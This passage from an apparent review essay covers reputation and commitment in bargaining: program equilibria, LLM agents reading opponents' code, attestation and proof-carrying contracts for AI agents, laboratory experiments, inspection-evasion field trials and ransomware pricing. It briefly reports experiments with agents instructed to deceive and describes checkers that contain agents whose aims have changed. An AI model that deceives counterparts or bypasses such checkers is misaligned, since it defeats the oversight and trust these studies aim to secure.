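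An ordinary party would therefore rather show that it is ordinary and accept anything above 0.1, so any split between 0.1 and 1.9 can be an equilibrium. Even if only half of the stubborn types are soft, any split between 0.5 and 1.5 is possible. Greater patience on both sides does not change this. At an interest rate of 1 per cent, the wait lasts 230 rounds but still reduces the value of the final agreement by the same proportion.

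Wolitzky proves more generally that, for any set of stubborn types, there is a way to add soft ones, without making stubbornness more common overall, that makes nearly every efficient division possible. He notes that this takes a large proportion of soft types among the stubborn ones, so a few would not overturn Abreu and Pearce's result. But a soft type is a counterpart who will later abandon his announced position, and such bluffing is common enough in negotiation that assuming many soft types is easier to accept than assuming truthful announcements. Contracts make the terms reliable once the parties have signed, but they do not help a negotiator predict whether a counterpart will hold his position until then.

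### Strategies that the other side can read

A party could remove this doubt by letting the counterpart read its strategy. Tennenholtz (2004) studied players who submit computer programs to act for them. Each program receives the other's source code before choosing an action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

Suppose the shop and the wholesaler meet only once, and each submits a program called CliqueBot, which keeps the deal if the other program is identical and cheats otherwise. Both then keep the deal and earn 5. A firm that submitted any other program would earn at most 2. The agreement does not depend on future dealings, so the discount factor does not matter. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's folk theorem, under which programs can achieve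 any feasible and individually rational payoffs in a single game.

CliqueBot is fragile because it recognises only exact copies of itself. If one firm writes its program in C++ and the other in Python, the programs will defect against each other, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. A more robust program, DupocBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate and defects if it finds none within a length limit. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues explain how it works in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) and verify their results with proof-checking software.

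Critch and colleagues (2022) showed that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other does. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a formal system can prove that a claim would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the claim itself. Here the claim is that both programs cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the claim true. The theorem therefore implies that such a proof exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

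Proofs of this kind may be impossible when the opponent is a large neural network. Cooper and colleagues therefore study programs that run the opponent's program instead. The simplest, by Oesterheld (2019), cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and the others all copy that move.

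In the trading example, a program that always cheats this opponent earns 8 with probability ε and 2 otherwise, or 2 + 6ε on average. It gains nothing by cheating if ε is at most 0.5. This is the same threshold as in the repeated deal, because each simulation works like another week of trading and 1 − ε takes the place of the discount factor. Oesterheld's program considers only the opponent's last simulated move, which limits the deals it can enforce. Cooper and colleagues extend it to longer histories and prove a folk theorem for programs that share a source of random numbers. Without that source, programs that rely on simulation cannot achieve everything Tennenholtz's programs can.

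A program may also have only partial information about its opponent, such as the fact that both use models from the same company. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that the more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation they could sustain in equilibrium.

### Language models that read each other's code

In a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament, code analysis was so unreliable that the top programs ignored their opponents' source code, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). Language models can read code much better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent who always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly for 88 per cent of the programs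 when the researchers hid the programs' descriptive names, and for 84 per cent when they also scrambled every other name in the code.

This is a useful skill but a limited test of trustworthiness. A program that cooperates for ten rounds and cheats in the eleventh counts as cooperative under this test, as does one that would never retaliate.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs for ten successive games against the same opponent. Before each new game, an agent could read the opponent's previous program. Agents instructed to deceive did not do substantially better than their opponents. In simulated populations playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over, depending on the initial mix. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their own payoff always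 took over.

The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first game and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted, and a model acting as judge classified only 9.9 per cent of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. But they adapted mostly by rewriting their programs between games, which is closer to ordinary repeated play than to Tennenholtz's idea, in which a program reacts to a change in the opponent's code before the change can do any damage. The experiment also gave every agent perfect access to the code its opponent would run, whereas a real counterpart would first have to verify that code.

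### Checking what a counterpart runs

A party could show one program and run another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an attestation as a verifiable claim that a counterparty can use without trusting its issuer. The claim might cover which version of a model an agent uses or what the agent is permitted to do. *Attested Agent Payment Authorization* (2026), a draft technical specification, explains that a digital signature alone is not enough because holding a key proves control of a secret but not which program is running. It also cites a study in which the median cost of shifting an AI agent's public reputation score was $0.0027, compared with a median payment volume of $0.70 per agent. At those prices, a good score is weak evidence of how an agent will behave.

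Suppose an AI agent does the shop's buying, and its operator may replace the model in any week. If attestation reveals the change before the wholesaler ships, the highest tolerable chance of replacement rises from about one in ten to one in six. Attestation does not make replacements rarer, and the operator may want to hide them. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a schedule of penalties under which an operator never gains by misreporting which model it has deployed.

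Knowing which program is running may still not settle a dispute about price. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, a working paper, distinguishes evidence about what an agent observed, called signal attestation, from evidence about which rule it followed, called execution attestation. Suppose a seller's agent promises to leave the buyer 20 per cent of the item's value, and the buyer's agent insists on 20 per cent. The seller's agent estimates the value at 10 and asks 8. The buyer's agent estimates it at 9 and will pay no more than 7.20. They fail to trade even though both honestly apply the same rule. In general, they can trade only if

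(1 − seller's promised share) × seller's estimate ≤ (1 − buyer's required share) × buyer's estimate,

where both shares are the part of the value that goes to the buyer.

Execution attestation would not help here, because it would only confirm that the seller's agent had kept its promise. Signal attestation might help, if the seller's evidence persuaded the buyer's agent to raise its own estimate to 10. If the buyer instead suspected that the seller's agent had estimated the value at 8 and left him nothing, execution attestation would resolve his doubt. Neither kind of evidence proves what the item is worth.

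Xie argues that verification can also make both sides less defensive. In a numerical example, a seller without attestation lets its agent charge whatever earns most, and the buyer's agent insists on 25 per cent of the estimated value. With attestation, the seller limits its agent to a lower price that more buyers accept, and the buyer insists on only 5 per cent. The seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10, before the cost of attestation. The example proves that such a shift is possible, but only within a narrow range. Xie sets the buyer's cost of using the stricter rule at 0.223, and on the paper's figures the buyer changes his rule only if that cost is between about 0.220 and 0.228.

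Xie also assumes that neither side can easily override its agent's rule once the agents have seen their information. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a way to enforce such a restriction. With every action, the agent must submit a proof that the action respects the contract, for example a spending limit of 2,000, and a checker blocks any action without a valid proof. Even an agent that has changed its aims cannot break these terms unless it can bypass the checker. *Proof of Execution* (2026) lists the practical assumptions behind a similar system separately from the cryptographic ones. The strongest practical assumption is that the log of actions is complete, which the designers ensure by giving only one component the credentials to act. For dealings between two organisations' agents, Mih's *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (2026) proposes that both sides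 sign a record of each important action, since either could edit a log that it kept alone.

An agent that is blocked from taking forbidden actions may still fail to do what it promised, even if its strategy never changes. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that AI agents have no means of keeping, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from an agent that will not be running tomorrow and cannot schedule a reminder.

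## Laboratory experiments with people

People's strategies can't be inspected like a computer program, so economists infer them from the choices people make in games whose payoffs the economists control. For example, they can tell a participant playing a worker something his employer doesn't know, decide whether the two will deal with each other again, and see whether the worker hides what he knows.

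### Hiding ability from an employer

Workers described the ratchet effect long before economists modelled it. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010) quote a tyre-plant employee, interviewed for a 1931 book, who said that the company cut the piece rate when workers raised their earnings to $12 a day. After that, the workers took care to earn no more than $7.

The effect was harder to find in a laboratory. In an experiment by Chaudhuri (1998), pairs of subjects interacted for two periods, and one subject in each pair had a private type. Most of these subjects revealed their type in the first period, even when an informed counterpart could use it against them. The counterparts often failed to use it. Charness and colleagues suspect the game was too complex and abstract for people to learn what was at stake.

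Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, ran their experiment in China with students and with managers who had dealt with government planners at work. In equilibrium, productive firms imitate unproductive ones to avoid tougher targets. The subjects moved towards this only gradually and never fully reached it. Multiplying the payments by five significantly increased strategic play at the start. Instructions that mentioned planners and managers made the managers play more strategically but had little effect on the students, so experience seems to help most when people recognise the situation.

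Charness and colleagues reduced the problem to two choices for each side. A firm rents a campus food stand to a worker, first for one week at a fee of 15 and then for two weeks at either 30 or 66. An able worker earns 35 in the first stage by working at full capacity, or 22.5 by holding back. In the second stage, he earns 70 if the fee is low and 34 if it is high. If the firm charges 66 only to workers who have shown they are able, he earns 69 in total by working at full capacity in the first stage and 92.5 by holding back.

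Students played the firms and the able workers. Two-thirds of the workers were less able and were played by a computer, which everyone knew would accept a low fee, produce little, and refuse a high fee. The firm saw how much its worker produced but not whether he was able. The students played five single-stage practice rounds, then 20 rounds of the two-stage game, with new random partners each round.

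Able workers held back about 4 per cent of the time in the practice rounds, where hiding their ability could gain them nothing. In the first stage of the two-stage game, they held back in 171 of 280 cases, or 61 per cent. This difference is good evidence that they were hiding their ability, since laziness or a dislike of high output would have made them hold back in the practice rounds too.

Individuals varied widely around the average of 61 per cent. Of the 14 students who played able workers in this treatment, four never held back and one chose almost at random. The other nine rarely worked at full capacity in the first stage, and did so mostly in the early rounds. An employer in this game would therefore face a mix of straightforward and strategic workers, like the weekly seller who does not know which kind of buyer she has.

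The firms used what they learned, charging 66 in 92 per cent of cases after high output and in 12 per cent after low output. Charging 66 after low output was a mistake. Only 23 per cent of those workers were able and the rest refused, so it would have earned about 15 on average, compared with 30 from the low fee.

At the rates the firms actually charged, holding back gained an able worker about 16.5 units a round. At 100 units to the euro, that is about 16 cents a round, or €3.30 over the 20 rounds. The students who never held back gave up very little money, and the Chinese results suggest that higher stakes would have made people strategic sooner. But the design also favours hiding, because the second stage lasts twice as long as the first. If the stages had been equally long and the firms had behaved the same way, holding back would have gained only about 2 units a round. The experiment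 shows that people hide their ability when the game is simple and the reward is clear, but it does not measure how often they do so at work, where an employer has many other ways to judge them.

### How competition changes the result

Charness and colleagues also ran two versions with competition. In one, each worker had two firms to choose from in each stage. In the other, each firm had two workers and could offer the second-stage contract to either. In total, 159 people took part in nine sessions, three for each of the three versions.

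The last two rows of the table show an able worker's estimated average earnings per round, based on the firms' actual behaviour. The estimates assume that he works at full capacity in the second stage and takes the cheapest offer he gets. For the version with two workers per firm, they also assume that firms chose the worker and the fee independently.

| | No competition | Two firms per worker | Two workers per firm |
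|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 56 | 63 | 40 |
| Able workers producing high output at first | 38% | 100% | 88% |
| Firms charging 66 after high output | 92% | 30% | 94% |
| Firms charging 66 after low output | 12% | 5% | 46% |
| Earnings from showing ability | 72 | 104 | 70 |
| Earnings from hiding it | 88 | 92 | 60 |

When workers could choose between firms, none hid his ability in any of 180 cases. A firm that charged 66 to a proven worker lost him whenever the other firm charged 30, which happened 48 times. Able workers received at least one low offer 97 per cent of the time, so they had almost nothing to lose by revealing their ability. Competition had much the same effect as a commitment by the firm not to use what it had learned, because a firm that used it against its worker was likely to lose him.

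When workers outnumbered firms, they mostly stopped hiding for a different reason. A worker who holds back gives up 12.5 now in the hope of a low fee later, but the firm may hire someone else. After low output, firms turned to the other worker first in 37 per cent of cases, and they often charged 66 anyway. Hiding was therefore no longer profitable, and workers did it in only 19 of 164 cases. One student accounted for 11 of those.

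These workers revealed their ability, but the firms charged nearly all of them the high fee and kept most of the gain. The experiment allowed only two fees, so a firm could not do what a real employer could, which is charge a proven worker slightly more and hope the increase is too small to make him leave.

### Stubbornness as a reputation

The basic version, with no competition, most closely resembles two-party bargaining, where changing partners is costly or impossible. A party there may also gain by showing a pattern of refusing to give way. Abreu and Gul's model of two parties who wait for each other to concede is hard to test with ordinary negotiators because nobody knows which kinds of stubborn opponent they consider possible. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) solved this in *Bargaining and Reputation* by adding stubborn opponents to the experiment.

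As the theory predicts, ordinary subjects copied these stubborn types. Embrey and colleagues also found "complementary types", who start by demanding only what a stubborn type would leave them, such as 40 per cent of the surplus if the stubborn type insists on 60. This avoids conflict if the other side really is stubborn.

The subjects made aggressive demands more often than the model predicts, and their disputes lasted longer. One possible reason is that subjects brought their own ideas of what a stubborn person demands, such as an equal split, which the experimenters could not remove. The longer disputes matter for applying the theory, because predicted losses from delay are usually the model's most practical output. The model worked best for people who knew which kinds of stubbornness to expect, and few real negotiators know this.

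Slembeck (1999), in *Reputations and Fairness in Bargaining*, studied reputation without introducing any special types. He used the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, neither gets anything. In most earlier experiments, people met a new opponent each round. Offers were often close to equal, which many economists saw as evidence that people care about fairness.

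A responder who meets a new proposer each round loses 3 by refusing an offer of 3 out of 10, and she cannot benefit if the refusal leads that proposer to offer more later. If she faces the same proposer every round and the refusal raises his later offers from 3 to 5, she recovers the loss in two rounds. The proposer also has a reason to be tough, since giving in to one refusal encourages her to refuse again. Slembeck found that people who kept the same opponent behaved more competitively on average and failed to agree more often. He concludes that the fairness in earlier experiments depended on giving people a new opponent each round.

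More disagreement between fixed opponents is hard to reconcile with Rubinstein's alternating-offers model, where two parties who know each other's payoffs agree at once. It fits the reputation models better. But a refusal alone does not reveal a person's motive. A responder may refuse 3 because she wants better offers later or because five rounds of low offers have made her angry. The last round is more informative, but only if everybody knows it is the last, since a responder who cares only about money should then accept any offer, while an angry one may still refuse.

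A responder who could commit in advance would not need a reputation. If she commits to refusing anything below 9 out of 10, the proposer's best choice is to offer 9 and keep 1. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) let people make such credible commitments before an ultimatum game. Responders did exploit them, but less than theory predicts. A Stackelberg value calculated from money payoffs alone may therefore overstate what responders will take, even when they can commit reliably.

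### Losing money to teach a counterpart

A player who notices how others learn can give them experiences that will lead them to do what he wants. *Sophisticated Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2002) calls this strategic teaching and models it. This is a simpler explanation for why people behave well or stubbornly than the one in reputation models, where they do so because others are unsure of their type.

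Camerer and colleagues start with a learner who gives each action a score. The score rises with what the action earned when he chose it and, to a lesser extent, with what it would have earned when he did not. The learner tends to pick actions with high scores. Camerer and colleagues then add a second kind of player, who knows that others learn in this way. If he is also patient, he picks actions partly for their effect on what the others will do next.

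One of their two games is the beauty contest, in which each member of a group picks a number and the winner is the person closest to some fraction of the average. Suppose the fraction is 70 per cent and last round's average was 50, so the winning number was 35. A simple learner moves towards 35. A player who expects everyone else to do this picks about 24.5.

Teaching matters more in their other game, a repeated trust game. Suppose a borrower meets eight lenders in turn. He gains 6 from a loan he repays, 15 from a loan he keeps, and nothing if he gets no loan. If he keeps the first loan and nobody lends to him again, he ends up with 15, but if he repays seven loans and keeps the eighth, he gets 57. He gives up 9 in each of the first seven rounds to keep the lenders confident. His strategy never changes, but a lender who judges him by those seven repayments will wrongly expect him to repay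 the eighth loan.

Camerer and colleagues report that a model with sophisticated players describes and predicts behaviour better than one with only simple learners. A model that includes teaching also predicts better than the standard theory of reputation, even when that theory allows for mistakes. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) tests a related model on 28 sessions with about 25,000 observations. The sessions also include entry games, where a firm may fight newcomers to deter others. The researchers first used games played only once to measure how many people are honest or aggressive by nature, instead of assuming the numbers. The teaching model then fitted "modestly better" than the competing model.

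A modest advantage is not surprising, because both theories predict that the borrower repays early and defaults late. They differ mainly in whether lenders make loans because they think he may be honest or because they have had good experiences with borrowers. *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information* uses 28 sessions of the same two games, and its model includes the equilibrium models as special cases. It can therefore always fit the same data at least as well as they do, so predicting new data is a more demanding test.

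Researchers can better infer a player's intention by asking what he expects his opponent to do. If Alice says that Bob will probably choose Left, and she picks an action that does badly against Left, she may be trying to change what he does later. Terracol and Vaksmann (2009), in *Dumbing Down Rational Players*, combined such statements with players' choices. They found that people consider how their actions will affect an opponent's beliefs, and that some give up immediate payoffs when they expect a large enough gain from teaching the opponent.

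Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence*, found that pairs were more likely to reach an equilibrium when one player acted as a teacher. A teacher accepts losses to keep choosing the action that belongs to an equilibrium he likes, until the other player follows. When the experimenters made teaching harder, fewer pairs reached an equilibrium, and those that did took longer. Deliberately departing from one's best response can therefore help both players, as being predictable does in the concert game.

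Stated beliefs are still imperfect evidence of intent. A player who picks a bad action may be confused or generous, or may have stated his belief carelessly. Asking him in every round what his opponent will do may also make him think more about the opponent's learning.

### People against predictable machines

When a computer replaces one of the players, the experimenters know exactly what rule the person faces. Shachat and Swarthout (2004), in *Do We Detect and Exploit Mixed Strategy Play by Opponents?*, had people repeatedly play a computer in a game whose only equilibrium requires both sides to randomise. The computer randomised, but often with probabilities that differed from the equilibrium ones. People generally noticed these deviations and exploited them, though some were much better at this than others.

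The larger the deviation, the sooner anyone can notice it. In matching pennies, it takes about 100 rounds to distinguish a player who shows heads 60 per cent of the time from a fair coin, but only about 11 if he shows heads 80 per cent of the time. Both figures are for a gap of two standard deviations, a common statistical threshold. The computer's probabilities also stayed fixed when people exploited them, so the experiment tested whether people can find a pattern, not how they cope when it changes in response.

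In *Rage Against the Machines*, Duersch, Kolb and colleagues (2010) report a large internet experiment in which people played against computers that responded to their choices. Each computer used one of several learning algorithms, and players weren't told which. The game was a duopoly, in which two firms each choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Many people tried to steer the algorithm, and they could exploit every type except one that imitates.

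For example, suppose a person and a computer each run a firm, the price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If both firms produce 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. The computer always chooses the best response to the person's last output. If the person raises his output to 6, he earns only 12 at first, because the computer is still producing 4. The computer then cuts its output to 3, and he earns 18 in every later round. He earns 4 less once and 2 more in each later round, so he is ahead after the third of those rounds.

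A computer that responds to the human player's average past output adjusts more slowly when he changes his output. If both have produced 4 for ten rounds, he has to produce 6 for 20 rounds before his earnings per round return to 16. An experiment with few rounds may therefore make such an algorithm look harder to exploit than it is over many rounds.

An imitator copies whichever firm earned more in the last round. Both firms sell at the same price, so as long as that price is positive, the firm that produces more earns more. If the person produces 6, the imitator copies him and the price falls to zero. If he cuts his output to 3 to set an example, the imitator earns more than he does and stays at 4. He cannot get the imitator to produce less, so he cannot exploit it. This protection is specific to games like the duopoly. A seller who copied the prices of whichever shop earned most would still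 learn nothing about how much her own customer is willing to pay.

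## Field evidence from enforcement and ransom negotiation

Outside the laboratory, the predictable party is often an organisation with a routine. Inspectors tend to visit the same places on the same days, and the people they inspect have good reason to work out the schedule. Researchers have tested how people respond to predictable inspections in two randomised trials, one in Chilean fish markets and one on Indian roads. Both trials covered learning and evasion but not bargaining, since nobody made or refused an offer and the inspectors followed schedules that the researchers had set in advance. Ransomware gangs bargain over a price, but the evidence on them comes from recorded cases, without a control group.

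### Inspectors in Chilean fish markets

Chile bans fishing for and selling Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. Fish vendors there work in groups, called circuits, that move between outdoor markets on fixed days of the week. In September 2015, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with the national fisheries service to randomly assign 106 circuits to different inspection schedules (*Slippery Fish*, 2022). The circuits covered the markets of five central regions, excluding the city of Santiago.

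Inspectors visited 83 of the circuits. In 39 they kept to a regular schedule, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at nine, and in 44 the day varied from week to week. Separately, 34 circuits received two visits a week and 49 received one. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

The inspectors' records would miss any fish that vendors had hidden from them, so Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak sent mystery shoppers who looked like ordinary customers and asked for hake even when none was on display. The shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls, and nobody told them which markets the inspectors were visiting.

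Hake became harder to buy during the month even in markets without inspectors. Where inspectors came, the share of stalls openly displaying it fell by a further 18 percentage points. But after adding the hake that vendors hid or passed off as frozen, the further fall was only 13 points, too small to distinguish reliably from chance. The type of schedule made a large difference:

| Inspections | Further fall in stalls selling any hake (percentage points) | Cost per fish saved |
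|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 6 | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable | 19 | $4.51 |
| Two visits a week | 7 | $17.79 |
| One visit a week | 16 | $4.13 |

If predictability made no difference, a gap as large as that between 6 and 19 would arise by chance about 4 times in 100. This is reasonably good evidence that unpredictable visits work better, though they cost more to organise.

Vendors evaded the inspectors in two ways. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was illegal too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors for it. Most of this hake had not really been frozen, since stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer "frozen" hake, and many vendors assured the shoppers that it was fresh.

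At the start of the month, few stalls hid their hake or called it frozen. By the end, nearly 70 per cent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits did, and after a fourth visit almost all of them did.

### Why more visits could lead to more sales

In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, a visit affects a vendor in two ways. It raises her estimate of how often inspectors come, which discourages her from selling. It also shows her how they search, which helps her fool them next time. Suppose a day's hake sales earn her *v*, the fine is *F*, and she puts the chance of an inspection at *p*. Selling openly gains her

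*v* − *pF*.

If she spends *c* on hiding the fish and this saves her from a fine with probability *g*, she gains

*v* − *c* − *p*(1 − *g*)*F*.

The probability *g* rises with the number of visits she has experienced.

In the simulations, the fine is 18 times the average profit from a day's sales, and hiding the fish costs a tenth of that profit. A vendor with average profits who can't fool the inspectors stops selling once she thinks an inspection is more than 5.6 per cent likely. If she has learned to hide the fish well enough to avoid seven fines in ten, she keeps selling until she thinks an inspection is more than 16.7 per cent likely. Extra visits that raise her estimate from 4 to 10 per cent therefore stop her from selling only if they haven't also taught her to hide the fish.

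In these simulations, frequent visits at first reduce sales faster than infrequent ones, then do worse for a while as vendors learn to evade, and finally do better again. The trial lasted only a month, so it could have reached the middle stage at most. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak say that the higher frequency "backfired", and by the last week vendors with frequent visits were selling more hake than those with infrequent ones. But a gap as large as the one between 7 and 16 points would arise by chance 28% of the time if frequency made no difference. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also had not specified their tests of the learning model before the trial. The claim that extra visits made matters worse is therefore plausible but unproven.

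The trial also tested an information campaign that used letters, flyers and posters to ask people not to buy hake in September. It reduced sales by 13 points at a cost of $4.98 per fish. Vendors in circuits that had only the campaign did not hide or "freeze" any hake, which suggests that these practices were a response to inspectors and not to publicity about the ban. Neither hiding fish nor learning the campaign's schedule would do much for vendors whose customers no longer want hake. The Chilean government later expanded the campaign.

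### Drunk drivers and police checkpoints

Police in the Indian state of Rajasthan had almost never set up checkpoints for drunk drivers before 2010, and they did not know whether to concentrate on the worst road or spread their checks around. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Duflo, Banerjee, Keniston and Singh, 2019) reports a trial that compared the two approaches. Each local police chief ranked the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. Some stations then always checked the best road, while others rotated at random among the three. They ran the checks between 7 and 10 p.m., one, two or three times a week.

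A pilot in 2010 covered 40 police stations. The main trial in 2011 covered 183, of which 123 ran checkpoints and the rest served as controls, according to *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that supports such trials.

Across all stations with checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by 17 per cent and night-time deaths by 25 per cent during the crackdown and the three months after it. The paper's abstract attributes these figures to rotating checkpoints alone. At stations with rotating checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by 29 per cent and deaths by 30 per cent. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. Daytime accidents increased where checkpoints rotated, perhaps because some determined drinkers started earlier in the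 day.

Fixed checkpoints were always on the best road, so they should have caught more drunk drivers than rotating ones if drivers had not adapted. With one check a week, they did catch more in the first two weeks. With two or three checks a week, this advantage disappeared within those two weeks. After six weeks, police stations that checked the same road more often caught fewer drunk drivers each night, while stations that rotated their checkpoints showed no such pattern.

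Stations with one weekly check at a fixed site and stations with three rotating checks a week both checked the best road about once a week. Yet the number of drunk drivers caught there fell with each earlier check only at the fixed stations. The best road was equally risky in both groups, but only drivers near fixed checkpoints could learn which other roads were safe. The likeliest explanation is that they moved to those roads.

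Drivers also drew conclusions about roads where they had not met the police. At the end of the trial, every station was supposed to hold one check on its second-best road. Stations that had run checkpoints caught 67 per cent fewer drunk drivers there than control stations. Even fixed stations, which had never checked that road before, caught far fewer. Duflo and colleagues suggest that these drivers took a checkpoint on one road as a sign that the other was risky too, and either stayed at home or moved to the third road. They estimate the effect on the second road would have taken 91 days to wear off.

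### What drivers expected, and why it matters

Duflo and colleagues used these results to estimate drivers' initial beliefs. They estimated that drivers expected a crackdown to last about three days and that, after one encounter with the police on the best road, drivers concluded the police would be there almost every night of the crackdown. Many of the individual estimates are imprecise, but they can be used to compare policies.

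For drivers with these beliefs, the best crackdown would last 82 days and put only 35 per cent of the checks on the most popular road. It has to be long and widely spread to convince drivers that the police will keep coming and will check the other roads too. If the police ran such campaigns regularly, drivers would learn roughly how long and how intense they are. The best crackdown would then last only 21 days, with 75 per cent of the checks on the most popular road, because heavy checking there would be enough to tell drivers that a new crackdown had begun. The policy that works best on people new to a routine may therefore be a poor choice once they know it.

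More frequent rotating checks reduced night accidents further, the opposite of what the Chilean estimates suggest about frequency, perhaps because drivers and vendors could learn different things. Vendors learned from an extra inspection where inspectors looked and which excuses they accepted, while drivers learned from an extra checkpoint that police were around, but not how to pass a breath test while drunk.

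Both trials support the advice from security-game theory to randomise patrols. But attackers in that theory already know how often the defender guards each target. The drivers and vendors had to learn this, and some of the gains from the new checks came because they did not yet know it.

### How gangs price a ransom

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for the key. Many gangs also steal the files and threaten to publish them. The two sides often bargain over the price, and the gang has had much more practice than most victims, who negotiate only once. A victim who never expects to meet the gang again may still claim she has little money, but unlike the weekly buyer, she has no reason to refuse an acceptable price just to get better terms next time.

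Hack and Wu, analysts at the security company Fox-IT, collected more than 700 negotiations involving two kinds of ransomware. Most date from 2019, and the rest from late 2020 and early 2021. In the earlier set, 116 of 681 victims (17 per cent) paid an average of about $401,000. For the later set, they report that 15 of 105 victims paid an average of $2.4 million, although elsewhere they say that this set contains only 30 negotiations.

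Early gangs charged everyone the same. CryptoLocker, which appeared in 2013, asked each victim for 400 dollars or euros. Later gangs adjusted the price to the victim. One Chinese group charged $3,000 per computer for fewer than ten machines and $260 per computer for 5,000 or more. In Fox-IT's earlier set, larger firms paid more in total but a smaller share of their annual revenue. The median was about 1.06 per cent for firms with revenue under $100 million and 0.22 per cent for larger ones. In the later set, one Fortune 500 company paid $14.4 million, or 0.08 per cent of its revenue.

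Hack and Wu's data do not establish their conclusion that the gangs knew how much victims would pay before the negotiations began. The data include revenue for only 32 of the 116 firms that paid in the earlier set, and those 32 paid between 0.04 and 7.8 per cent of it. Three firms with revenues of about $7 million paid $67,000, $87,000 and $369,000, so nobody could have predicted those amounts from revenue alone.

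The gangs may have known more than that. Some looked through victims' financial statements, and some considered how many computers they had encrypted or how much publicity the attack would attract. But the comparison with revenue includes only firms that paid, so it cannot show how often a gang asked for too much and got nothing. Hack and Wu also warn that the victims they studied may not be representative.

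More recent figures point to larger payments. *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by the security company Sophos in which the median payment rose from $400,000 in 2023 to $2 million in 2024. About 56 per cent of the organisations whose data attackers had encrypted recovered it by paying, more than three times the share of victims who paid in Fox-IT's data. The survey depends on what organisations choose to report. Its mean payment of $3.96 million is higher than its average demand of $2.73 million, so the two averages probably describe different groups of victims. Neither the survey nor Fox-IT's data reliably shows how often victims in general pay.

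### Why an attacker returns the files

Once a victim has paid, returning her files brings the gang no more money from her, and helping her decrypt them takes time. *Ransomware and Reputation* (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019) examines when a gang should return the files anyway. In the paper's model, a gang attacks one victim after another and demands a ransom from each without knowing how much she values her files. She pays if the value of her files to her, discounted for the chance that she will not get them back, is more than the ransom.

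Suppose victims' files are worth anything from 0 to $1,000, with every value equally likely, and returning them costs the gang $10. If victims trust the gang completely, its best ransom is $505, which 49.5 per cent of them will pay. Keeping one victim's files saves $10. If no later victim ever trusts the gang again, it also loses an expected $245 per attack from then on. Returning the files is therefore worthwhile at any discount factor above about 0.04. (Cartwright and Cartwright give 0.02 for the equivalent case, but their own general formula leads to 0.04 once it includes the chance that the next victim refuses to pay.)

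This changes if victims cannot tell one gang from another. A gang that returns files then bears the whole cost but improves the reputation of all gangs only slightly, so it does better to keep them. If every gang does this, victims should stop paying. Cartwright and Cartwright cite survey evidence that victims who pay recover their data about half the time. They note that some gangs may always return files while others never do, or individual gangs may return them only sometimes. A victim who can identify the gang knows what to expect in the first case, but in the second she cannot be sure even if she knows the gang's full record.

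A long record can also make cheating safer. If victims judge a gang by how it treated its last 100 paying victims, and the gang's discount factor is 0.9, cheating one victim costs it about $23 in lost future payments, more than the $10 it saves. If victims look at the last 1,000, one failure lowers the gang's success rate from 100 to 99.9 per cent and costs it only about $2.25, so it gains by cheating now and then. Cartwright and Cartwright prove that, however patient the gang is, it will not return every victim's files if victims look at a large enough sample. A victim who wants to keep a gang honest should therefore give most weight to its latest cases.

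The gang is in the same position as the buyer who meets 100 sellers in turn, except that it wants a reputation for keeping promises rather than for refusing high prices.

### Bargaining while the losses mount

Zhang and colleagues model the negotiation as a limited number of rounds in which the gang and the victim make alternating offers. They let the value of the decryption key fall as the victim's losses accumulate, instead of discounting future payoffs as Rubinstein does. Suppose an outage would cost a firm $1 million, spread evenly over ten days. At the start, the key could save the firm the whole $1 million. After three days, it could save only $700,000, because the firm has already lost $300,000.

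Waiting therefore lowers the most the firm would pay, which gives the gang a reason to settle early. But the firm can lose by waiting even if it gets a discount. If it holds out for three days and the ransom drops from $800,000 to $600,000, it saves $200,000 but loses $300,000 to the outage.

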